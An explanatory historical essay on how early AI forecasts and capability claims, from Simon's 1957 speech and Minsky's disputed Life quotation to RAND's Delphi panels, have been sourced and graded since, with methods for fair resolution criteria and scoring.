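# How 1970s forecasts and claims about artificial intelligence have been judged since

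## The forecasts, the programs and the people who later judged them

Artificial intelligence became a named research field in the mid-1950s, when a few American scientists set out to program computers to do things that had until then required a human mind. They predicted what machines would be doing in ten or twenty years and made claims about what their own programs could already do. Many of the dates they gave fell in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Historians, forecasters and AI researchers have been judging these predictions and claims ever since. Their judgments differ, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they asked different questions.

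### Forecasts and capability claims

A *forecast* is a statement about what machines will be able to do by some later date, and a *capability claim* is a statement about what an existing program can already do. A speech that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957 contains good examples of both. He wrote it with his colleague Allen Newell and delivered it at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

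The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's chapter on Simon quotes a fuller wording of this last forecast, which also allows for "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

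Simon made his capability claims in the same speech. He told the diners that one program found proofs of mathematical theorems. He said a computer in industry designed small electric motors, from the customer's specifications to the finished design, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, he said, composed music that a competent judge had told him was aesthetically interesting. His most famous line, "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", is also a capability claim, but a far vaguer one.

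A forecast and a claim about an existing program call for different evidence. People at the banquet had to wait to check the chess forecast, and then agree on what would count as fulfilling it. Anyone who knew checkers and had access to the machine could have tested the checkers claim that same week, but very few people had access, and "pretty fair" is vague. The difference between a forecast and a claim can also be small. Simon's claim about ILLIAC and his forecast about music concern almost the same achievement, which one competent judge vouched for in 1957 and "critics" in general were supposed to recognize by 1967.

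A forecast's *horizon* is the number of years between when it is made and the date it names, which is ten years for all four of Simon's. Some predictions have no horizon. In a 1961 panel discussion, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the day, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The *resolution criterion* is the rule that decides whether and when a forecast came true. For the chess forecast, one possible criterion is a match victory over the reigning champion. A criterion for the music forecast would first have to specify which critics count.

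### From Dartmouth to expert systems

The usual starting point is a 1955 funding proposal. John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They expected a significant advance by the end of the summer on at least one of several problems, including language and abstraction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes and analyses the passage.

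Over the next decade, several founders predicted when much more ambitious goals would be met. Muehlhauser (2016) found the original wording of many of these forecasts. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes another, Simon's forecast for 1970, in his 2023 Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. The table lists the forecasts with target dates between 1967 and 1980.

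| Made | By | What machines would do | Horizon | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Hold the world chess title, and three other things | 10 years | 1967 |
| 1960 | Simon | Duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information handling | 10 years | 1970 |
| 1963 | McCarthy, as a goal for his Stanford project | Be fully intelligent | 10 years | 1973 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good, mathematician | Start from a baby's level, learn, then design better machines | 16 years | 1978 |
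| 1960 | Simon | Be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 20 years | 1980 |
| 1960 | A US Air Force study group, quoted by J. C. R. Licklider | Do much military thinking unaided, but not before the date given | About 20 years | 1980 |

The entries do not all carry the same weight. The McCarthy goal, for instance, comes from a book that the roboticist Hans Moravec published twenty-five years later. Good revised his date, and by 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

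Not everyone in the field talked this way. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that search by rules of thumb. He expected little that was spectacular over the same period from attempts to imitate the brain's nerve cells, unless there was a breakthrough in the study of the brain. The period for both forecasts ended in the 1970s or early 1980s.

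Most of the machines in the table would count as *human-level AI*, meaning machines as capable as an adult human across intellectual work. There are many similar phrases, such as "intelligence at adult human level", which a 1972 poll of computer scientists used. The chess forecast requires a much less capable machine.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, developed the *Delphi study* to give governments and their advisers something more orderly than individual guesses. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe an early and well-known one in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels, including one on automation, each completed four questionnaires spaced about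 two months apart.

For each possible development, every panellist assigned probabilities to a series of periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which that person gave it an even chance. For chemical control of hereditary defects, the median year in the second round was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. After the panel, whose membership had changed slightly, saw those figures and read a reworded question, the median moved to 2000 and the middle half narrowed to 1989–2015. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the more precise wording had helped narrow the range, but were less sure what had moved the median. They did not claim that the dates were reliable.

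By about 1970 the claims about what programs could already do had become more interesting than the forecasts. Many of the new programs worked in a *microworld*, a small artificial setting that left out most of the difficulty of the real world. The best known was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) describes it in detail. SHRDLU's world consisted of simulated toy blocks and a gripper on a computer screen, and a user typed orders in ordinary English. When told to pick up a big red block, the program first found room for the green block on top of it and moved the green block out of the way. When told to grasp the pyramid in a scene that held three, it printed that it did not understand which one the user meant.

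Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gives a fair sample of what experts were then claiming. Donald Michie ran research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, so he was describing his own field and partly his own laboratory. He wrote that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play at the level of a good county player. This is more exact than Simon's "pretty fair", since the program could in principle be tested against county players. Michie also reported that DENDRAL, a chemistry program, outperformed post-doctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds. He described a robot arm at Stanford that assembled a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, without vision, using mechanical feedback. Another robot, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had to plan how to push boxes between rooms so that one box reached a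 given room and no box was ever in the same room as a certain wedge.

Criticism had been building for some years. In 1966 an American committee known as ALPAC reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". The first statement is a claim about capability and the second is a forecast, so sceptics' records can be judged too. American funding for translation research then largely ended. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nerve cells, could not do certain things. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole field in a 1965 paper and a 1972 book, and in Britain Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues debated its prospects in the *Lighthill Report* (1973). Some of the founders grew more cautious. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that success needed conceptual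 breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that few outcomes could contradict it.

During the 1970s many researchers turned from general problem-solvers to the *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field. DENDRAL already worked much like this. It used stored knowledge of chemistry to list the fragments a molecule must contain and those it could not, and so avoided searching through every possible structure. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders in the 1980s. Claims for expert systems are usually narrower than anything in Simon's speech, and the obvious comparison is with the specialists whose rules the programs apply.

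### Who the judges are

Historians were the first of these later judges. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote what Haigh calls the first major history of AI, followed the people and their laboratories. At the field's main conference in 1977, she noted, those who had been at Dartmouth and their students still gave most of the invited papers. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history traces how researchers' expectations changed as problems proved hard. Nilsson was an insider who had spent fifty years in the field and had headed SRI's AI centre for a time. He wanted to record what people had tried and what had worked, partly because ideas that an earlier generation dropped might succeed on better hardware. He also knew the objection to histories by insiders. In his preface he recalls that Newell wrote in 1982 that the time for "real histories" of AI, with proper objectivity, had certainly not yet come.

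Haigh is a professional historian who asks about institutions. According to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, he set out in one talk to explain where the AI "brand" came from, why it attracted researchers and sponsors, and how it became an established part of computer science. In his Communications of the ACM column, he writes that scientists who write history tend to leave "indelicate questions about the influence of money" to people like him, but that AI's insiders have been unusually willing to organise their story around government funding.

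People who study forecasts care less about why Simon made his statement than about what kind of statement it was and how such statements tend to turn out. Armstrong and colleagues wanted tools for deciding how far to trust predictions that have not yet come due. They count any statement about future AI that could prove false as a prediction, including conditional scenarios, plans (such as the Dartmouth proposal) and claims about obstacles, as well as dates. Their database holds 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which give timelines. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on when human-level AI may arrive, focused more narrowly on the 1972 poll. Its page *Michie Survey* reports the results, and its companion post *Michie and overoptimism* compares the time horizons in that poll with those that experts gave some four decades later.

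Muehlhauser was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was deciding how seriously to take risks from advanced AI. He wanted to know whether the record of past forecasts gave it reason to adjust its expectations. This led him to ask, as historians seldom do, whether he would have believed the optimists if he had relied on the books and experts available in the 1960s.

The AI researchers who look back are judging their own work or their teachers'. In a 2004 e-mail that Nilsson prints, Winograd compared the way SHRDLU operated with whatever goes on in human brains. Others looked back to give warnings. In 1984, when expert systems were in fashion, Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior researchers by urging the field to discipline itself and educate the public before inflated hopes brought on an "AI winter", a collapse of confidence and funding. These researchers know the programs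 better than anyone else, but they have reputations at stake and their memories may have changed.

Later judgments of AI in the 1970s depend heavily on which question the writer asks. Many online summaries describe a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980, while Nilsson calls roughly 1975–1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. These accounts conflict over funding. Haigh looked instead at the number of people in the field, using membership of the main American special interest group for AI, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. In a later Communications of the ACM column, he places the real winter after the expert-system bubble of the 1980s. Crevier asked how near the intelligent machine seemed and found it no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. He and Haigh can both be right, because a field can nearly triple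 in size without getting closer to its goal.

### Judging fairly

Three biases could distort all of these judgments. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. A reader who knows that translation research lost its American funding after 1966 may feel that anyone could have seen it coming in 1960. *Outcome bias* means judging the quality of a decision or argument by how things turned out, such as praising a forecaster's insight when they picked the right date by rolling dice. A *selection effect* arises when the forecasts we still have, or can already grade, are not typical of all that people made. As a possible example, Muehlhauser suggests that early researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to publish a date than Simon or Minsky had.

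Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting a falsifiable statement, stating its hidden assumptions, using any available evidence, and asking how reliable the expert's judgement is likely to be. The rough procedure below for judging fairly adds precautions against the three distortions and a separate test for programs.

1. Find the original words, with their date and context, and check that the person really said them.
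2. Decide whether the statement is a forecast or a capability claim, and put it in a form that could turn out false.
3. For a forecast, fix the resolution criterion before looking at the outcome.
4. Score the forecast against that criterion, taking account of its horizon and of any confidence the forecaster expressed.
5. Ask what other forecasts people made at the time, and why some survived and others did not.
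6. For a capability claim, find out what the program did, on which inputs and with how much human help. Compare it with a test agreed in advance or with people doing the same task.
7. Set later knowledge aside and ask what a careful person could have concluded at the time, keeping that verdict separate from the score.

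## Finding out what was actually said

Most readers know the forecasts of this period from one-line quotations that have been copied several times since the original. To check a quotation, a judge finds the earliest text, reads the sentences on either side, and asks whether the words come from the forecaster or from a reporter. If the forecaster denied them, the date of the denial matters too, because people have more reason to disown a forecast once it has failed. Muehlhauser checked two of the most commonly quoted forecasts this way. Marvin Minsky's supposed promise of human-level AI within eight years rests on the word of a single unreliable reporter. Herbert Simon's forecast about "any work that a man can do" is genuine but is often misdated.

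### Minsky in Life magazine

On 20 November 1970, Life magazine ran a feature on Shakey, a wheeled robot at SRI that could plan and carry out simple tasks. The contents page advertised "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own" (Life, 1970). In the feature, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Taken at face value, this is a forecast of human-level AI between 1973 and 1978.

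People still repeat it as fact. A post at AIWS.net, *This week in The History of AI*, does so and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Muehlhauser is far more careful, but in his transcription the machine will "be able to" educate itself, where Darrach printed "begin to". The error is harmless, but a reader would need the magazine page to notice it.

The rest of the article gives a more mixed picture than the quotation. Darrach wrote that he smiled at his own credulity, as if clever science fiction had fooled him. He then asked other researchers, whom he did not name, about the timetable. Many thought it a little wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. Darrach also reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort that autumn to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary had not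 eaten her little lamb for lunch. A researcher still struggling with that problem could have hoped for a machine with average human intelligence by 1978, but it would have been odd to predict one by 1973.

Darrach made mistakes that anyone can verify. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout, but SRI's *Shakey the Robot* uses its makers' spelling, "Shakey". He called Alan Turing "Ronald". He gave Minsky's age as 42, but *Marvin Minsky* gives his birth date as 9 August 1927, which made him 43 when the issue appeared, though he would still have been 42 if they spoke before his birthday. Darrach also wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players. If he meant Samuel's program, even Michie rated it no better than a good county player.

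In his wildest passage, Darrach wrote that with the right equipment and some basic instructions, the robot could roam the moon for months without a signal from earth and decide for itself to bridge crevices with planks. The historian Daniel Crevier commented that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors". *1967*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, reproduces part of SRI's original proposal, which set a long-range goal for 1970 to 1980 of developing machines that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment. Darrach may have heard about that goal and mistakenly written it up as something the robot could almost do already. If he made the same mistake in a conversation with Minsky, he would have reported a hope as a prediction with a date.

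In the opening scene, Darrach described hurrying along a corridor behind Shakey while it inspected one room after another, found a block on a platform, pushed a ramp into place and rolled up it. Bertram Raphael, one of the heads of the project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that none of this happened in front of Darrach. He said the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Other evidence fits his account. The ramp task was real, and a picture of it dates from October 1969, but Raphael wrote in a 1976 book that the team replaced nearly everything except the robot's hardware between late 1969 and the end of 1971. Darrach could have taken the scene from a film or somebody's description.

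Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". This damages Darrach's credibility, but it does not settle what Minsky said. Raphael worked in California and Minsky at MIT, and nothing suggests that Raphael heard Minsky's conversation with Darrach. Raphael's description also covers quotations that were real but taken out of context.

### Minsky's denial

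McCorduck wrote that Minsky was so annoyed that he produced "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". Crevier wrote in 1993 that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. If both are right, the early denial counts in Minsky's favour, because the forecast still had years to run and had not yet failed. But he had other reasons to disown the article. Darrach had also quoted him complaining that the Pentagon officials who paid for most AI research did not seem to understand how dangerous it was.

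The letter is missing, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. McCorduck's history first came out in 1979, nine years after the event, and the passage may not have been in that edition, since Muehlhauser cites the one from 2004. The earliest denial in Minsky's own words that Muehlhauser quotes is from an interview published in 1997, nineteen years after the last date in the forecast. In it, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

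In the same interview Minsky said that he had really held to "realism", as in John McCarthy's remark that with really hard work an intelligent system would arrive in "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could not trace Minsky's use of this line further back than 1981, or McCarthy's version further back than 1977. Minsky's recollection also conflicts with what he had published. In 1961 he expected that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was "convinced" that a single generation would bring nearly all of the intellect within the reach of machines. He would not have written that if he had seriously allowed for four hundred years. People's memories of their past opinions tend to drift towards their present ones, so the 1997 recollection is weak evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970, even if he was sincere.

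He may also have said it without meaning it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him not to use such a remark unless Minsky repeated it three times. A visiting reporter in 1970 may have had no such warning.

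Life attributed the forecast to Minsky, and he denied it, probably at once. The reporter, Darrach, got a good deal else wrong. None of this shows that Darrach invented the quotation or that Minsky was cautious in 1970. The quotation should be left out of any count of Minsky's correct and incorrect forecasts. His 1967 forecast can replace it, since he wrote that one himself and it is also bold.

### Simon's twenty years

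There is no such doubt about who wrote Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". The text dates from 1960, so the forecast was due in 1980. Simon reprinted it in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which many people quote as the source. The timeline in *Intelligence is not Artificial* lists the forecast under 1965, and AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online tracker of failed AI predictions, gives the deadline as 1985, twenty years after the reprint. The five-year difference doesn't affect whether Simon was right, but it matters to anyone comparing the dates of many forecasts. It also matters to anyone who wants to know what Simon thought after five more years of research, because a reprint doesn't show that.

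Muehlhauser's more interesting objection is that, in context, it is unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage over machines in many kinds of work. Simon's examples were some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, services that depend on meeting people face to face, and jobs that involve handling rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

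In the economics of trade, a worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if the other is better at the task. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or dig two metres of trench, while a person can check five invoices or dig one metre. The machine is better at both, but it leaves 50 invoices unchecked for each metre it digs, while the person leaves only five. It therefore makes sense for the person to dig. So a forecast that people will keep a comparative advantage in digging is compatible with a forecast that machines will outdo them at everything.

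Simon kept the technical and economic points separate. He began the sentence about what machines would be able to do with "Technologically" and the next one, about which jobs people would keep, with "Economically". So the context does not soften the technical claim in the way Muehlhauser suggests. Simon's other statements support this reading. In the 1957 speech that Conversable Economist reproduces, he expected machines to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", though he gave no date beyond "a visible future". Elsewhere in 1960 he predicted that machines would match the brain's problem-solving and information handling within ten years. When Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared the view.

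Muehlhauser does have a narrower point. Simon wrote of "machines" in the plural, and a thousand special-purpose devices could between them do any work a person can do without any one of them having general intelligence. Simon also predicted that people in the firm of 1980 would be "somewhat less involved" in its daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that performed it. Most people who expected a general artificial mind would have predicted a bigger change. The passage contains two forecasts, an extreme one about what machines could do and a mild one about employment, and someone grading Simon should score both.

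### Forecasts with better sources

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Michie on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, put his forecasts in his own publications and revised them openly. Muehlhauser quotes four of them.

| Written | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", soon put to work designing a better one | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (roughly 1972 to 1989) |
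| 1962 | A machine raised from a baby's level that helps design its successor, leading to an "explosive development in science" | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any human in every intellectual activity | More probably than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Good was unusually explicit about his uncertainty. His 1959 estimate applied only if what he predicted happened within a hundred years, which he considered "odds on" but not certain. In 1962 he put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his central date moved sixteen years later, though the comparison is not exact because he defined the machine differently in 1962 and 1970.

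A fifth forecast is less securely sourced. In 1972 the editor Steve Coles wrote in SIGART, the newsletter of the main American society for AI researchers, that Good believed an ultraintelligent machine would follow within five years of a chess program able to beat the world champion. Coles took this from an article by Michie in New Scientist, so the claim is third-hand. Michie was a close friend of Good's and probably had the gist right, but the exact terms are less certain, and a forecast of the form "no more than five years after" depends on them. The forecast also has no calendar date. Coles's own rating table put the best chess program of 1972 at 1500 points and the champion, Bobby Fischer, at 2824.

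Minsky's 1967 forecast comes from the second page of a book. He wrote that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The source is secure, but the wording is vague. A generation might be 25 years or 30, and "substantially solved" could still leave much of the problem unsolved.

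McCarthy's "five to 500 years" reached the public through journalists, as the Life quotation did, but it is much more trustworthy. It appeared in a 1977 article, a second article in 1978 gave the same figures, and by 1981 Minsky was repeating it to a reporter as "four to 400 years". McCarthy is not known to have objected. In the earliest version he also explained, in what sound like carefully chosen words, that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. However, he was discussing the future of AI in general in 1977 and domestic robots in 1978, so the range looks more like a stock reply to reporters than a calculated estimate.

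The line also doesn't show what McCarthy had believed earlier. According to Nils Nilsson's history, McCarthy said at a 2006 conference that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was "harder than we thought". Memories half a century old deserve suspicion. But McCarthy was admitting a mistake, whereas Minsky's 1997 recollection cleared him of one, and people have less reason to misremember things to their own discredit.

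### What researchers would say, and to whom

Even a forecaster's own words were meant for a particular occasion and audience. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct one such occasion. In June 1972 ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Michie organised the meeting with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Most of the ten were AI researchers, including McCarthy, but Michie also invited Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a "lay assessor".

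Michie gave the men a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He asked when they expected machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". He later put the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists. The group drew up a list of dangers, including "aids for political megalomaniacs", loss of control over systems too complex to understand, and cut-throat international competition. Yet they all signed a conclusion that recommended no action. They agreed that computing and automation were already having social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

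Powell argues that it was disingenuous to claim it was "too early" to speculate, and attributes the claim partly to fear for research funds and partly to the men's own rosy speculations. The evidence about money mostly concerns Michie. In April 1971 he was planning a meeting about threats: unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's picture of their own intellect. When Cordell Green of Stanford wrote up the topics in 1972, they were roughly balanced between benefits and risks. Between those dates, James Lighthill was preparing his review of British AI research, and Michie knew it was likely to move money away from his laboratory. McCarthy had a different reason to wait. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, he expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies.

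The timing is consistent with Powell's argument but doesn't prove it. Powell writes only that the Lighthill report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities, and notes that scientists in both countries were turning towards industry as government money for basic research ran short. Balfour, who had no AI laboratory to protect, also doubted that the time was right. Michie later asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications and tried to arrange another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He would hardly have done so if he had mainly wanted to keep an awkward subject away from his funders.

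Powell's study needs the same checks as the Life article. Powell corrects the AI historian Margaret Boden's claim that McCarthy refused to go to Lake Como. The Rockefeller Foundation's papers show that he was there as an expert speaker. But Powell's source for McCarthy's remark that it was "too early to speculate" is the same page of Boden's book that contains this mistake, so the remark needs a better source. Powell also places McCarthy at MIT, though he had been at Stanford for years. The archival evidence about the group as a whole is stronger. Michie asked these men to predict when human-level AI would arrive and to judge the risk of a takeover, and at the end of that week they signed a statement that left the subject for later.

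## Deciding what counts as a forecast come true

A forecast can be hard to grade even when its exact wording is known. In 1964 a panel of scientists told the RAND Corporation when they expected "automated language translators". By 1970 the US Air Force was using a program called SYSTRAN to translate Russian into rough English. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista offered SYSTRAN's translations on the web for free. By about 2015 a phone could translate a menu or a simple conversation well enough for a tourist's needs. The panel was slightly too cautious if a judge accepts the Air Force's program, but about forty years too hopeful if the judge requires translation as good as the phone's.

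### RAND's forecasts for the 1970s

The RAND panels expected several such developments in the 1970s. Gordon and Helmer charted the events in order of their median dates and gave exact years for some, so neighbouring events can be dated to within a few years. Automatic translators fall between new ultra-light building materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975). Automatic libraries and automated searches of legal information both fall between the tracking of all aircraft (1974) and widespread automatic decision-making by managers (1979).

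The table lists these dates beside two possible outcomes for each forecast. The later outcomes are dated roughly, and another judge could place them several years earlier or later.

| Forecast | Median date | First regular use | Event came | Good enough for everyday use, and open to the public | Event came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language translators | 1971–75 | 1970, US Air Force | 1–5 years early | About 2015 | 40–44 years late |
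| Automatic libraries | 1974–79 | 1971, the medical index MEDLINE | 3–8 years early | About 1995 | 16–21 years late |
| Legal look-up | 1974–79 | 1973, the LEXIS service for lawyers | 1–6 years early | About 1995 | 16–21 years late |

Someone could praise the panels by citing the first set of outcomes, or mock them by citing the second, without misstating a fact.

The forecasts' exact wording rules out some of these choices. The chart describes libraries "looking up and reproducing copy", but MEDLINE supplied only references, and readers still had to find the articles themselves, so 1971 is too early for that forecast. Translators appear twice in the study because the automation panel gave its own date for an "automatic language translator" with "correct grammar". The panel's median date fell between 1974 and 1979, and SYSTRAN's English in 1970 was not grammatical enough to fit that description.

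The study also contained a partial rule for deciding when a forecast had come true, which later graders could easily miss because it is in a questionnaire in the appendix. The science panel was to date a gradual development from the time when its effect on society would "no longer be negligible". By that rule, the Air Force's program came too early to count, and the phone of 2015 is too strict a test. The free web service of 1997 is a reasonable choice, which means translation arrived 22 to 26 years later than forecast. A judge should prefer the rule the forecasters worked under, even if it leaves room for argument, to one invented fifty years later.

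Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a single date for things that happen gradually. They explained that precise questions tend to read like legal documents, which would have put off many of the experts. Other studies were more precise. Firschein and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts separately for the date of a prototype and the date of a commercial product. Baudin (2020) reproduces a manufacturing forecast that by 1990 more than 50 percent of the machine tools produced would be parts of larger, computer-controlled systems. Someone with the industry's production figures could check that forecast after deciding what counts as a system.

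A median date is also a weaker claim than it looks, because it gives the event only an even chance of happening by then. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which the panel was 90 percent confident, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. For an event the panel expected in eight years, that means a little over fourteen years, or about 1978. The panel therefore allowed for translators being several years late, but hardly for their arriving in 1997 and certainly not in 2015.

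Many popular accounts judge the forecasts by the wrong number. DesignTAXI's *Past Predictions For 2020 Are Nowhere Near Reality So Far* reprints a list in which RAND's experts expected a military force on the moon in 1999. The panel's median answer was "never". The year 1999 was the lower quartile, meaning that only the most hopeful quarter of the panel expected it by then. The same list gives 1998 for recording information directly on the brain, for which the median was 2600. A version of the list on a martial-arts forum, *Future Predictions in 1964 by Noble Prize winners*, describes its dates as the earliest the experts thought achievable. That is closer to the truth, but most readers will still think the experts as a group expected soldiers on the moon by 1999.

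### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell forecast that by 1967 a computer would have discovered and proved an important new mathematical theorem. Whether they were right depends mostly on what counts as important. In the late 1960s a program called SAM, with a mathematician guiding it from the keyboard, proved a small new result about lattices, a type of algebraic structure. The result became known as SAM's lemma. If any new theorem counts, Simon and Newell were right, or nearly right. But few mathematicians would call the lemma important, and the better candidates came later.

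| Criterion | What met it | Year | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important new theorem whose proof depends on a computer | The four-colour theorem | 1976 | 9 |
| A computer finds the proof of a known open problem by itself | The Robbins problem | 1996 | 29 |
| The same, for a problem that mathematicians in many fields consider important | Erdős's unit distance problem | 2026 | 59 |

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check them. Nobody disputes the theorem's importance, but it would be a stretch to say that the computer "discovered" it, because Appel and Haken devised the strategy and the computer did checking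 that was too long for people to do by hand.

The Robbins problem is whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". It had been open since the 1930s when William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory gave it to his program EQP, which found a proof after searching for about eight days. McCune chose the search settings, but no human had the idea for the proof. The importance of the result is in doubt, since the problem was well known to logicians and algebraists but to few others.

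In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This satisfies both halves of the forecast on almost any reading. A very strict judge could still object that Erdős, not a machine, thought of the question. On that reading, a computer would have to propose an important theorem as well as prove it, which is more than most people would think Simon meant.

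The Robbins proof is probably the fairest choice, because Simon's sentence is about what the computer does, and in 1996 the computer did it. Reasonable people could choose either of the others. Depending on the choice, the wait was 19, 39 or 69 years instead of 10. Whichever they choose, anyone who takes the word "important" seriously has to conclude that the forecast failed by at least nine years.

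Most people date the chess forecast to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, thirty years after the deadline. Taken literally, the forecast has still not come true, because Simon and Newell said that a computer would *be* the world's chess champion, and the 1997 match was not for the title. But they made an exception for rules that bar computers, and the championship's organisers do not admit them, so a fully literal judge would have to void the forecast. That seems silly, since Simon's audience surely understood him to mean that a computer would play better than any person. Quartz reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 2000, which needs no such interpretation. The chess master David Levy left even less to interpretation by agreeing the terms of a bet in advance.

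Their other two forecasts, about music and psychology, are harder to judge. By the 1990s David Cope's program EMI was writing imitation Bach that some concert audiences took for the real thing, but that doesn't show that critics would find much value in the music itself. Few of the psychological theories published in 1967 were computer programs, but Simon and Newell's forecast also allowed for theories in the form of qualitative statements about programs. If a psychologist wrote in 1967 that people store and retrieve memories, that could be read as a statement about the mind or about a program, so two careful people could go through the same journals and reach very different totals.

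Leaving out undecidable forecasts changes the score. Suppose a judge grades 100 forecasts and finds 40 true, 35 false and 25 undecidable. The success rate is 53 percent if the judge leaves out the undecidable ones, 40 percent if they count as failures, and 65 percent if they were all actually true. The judge should publish all three counts, because leaving out the undecidable forecasts makes a forecaster who is vague whenever the evidence is thin look better than they deserve.

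### Panels of judges

Using several graders reduces the influence of any one of them. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently rate these forecasts on a five-point scale. Forecasts that had come true were rated 1 if they were remarkable and 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet but might, a 4 meant that the forecast was just wrong, and a 5 amounted to "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

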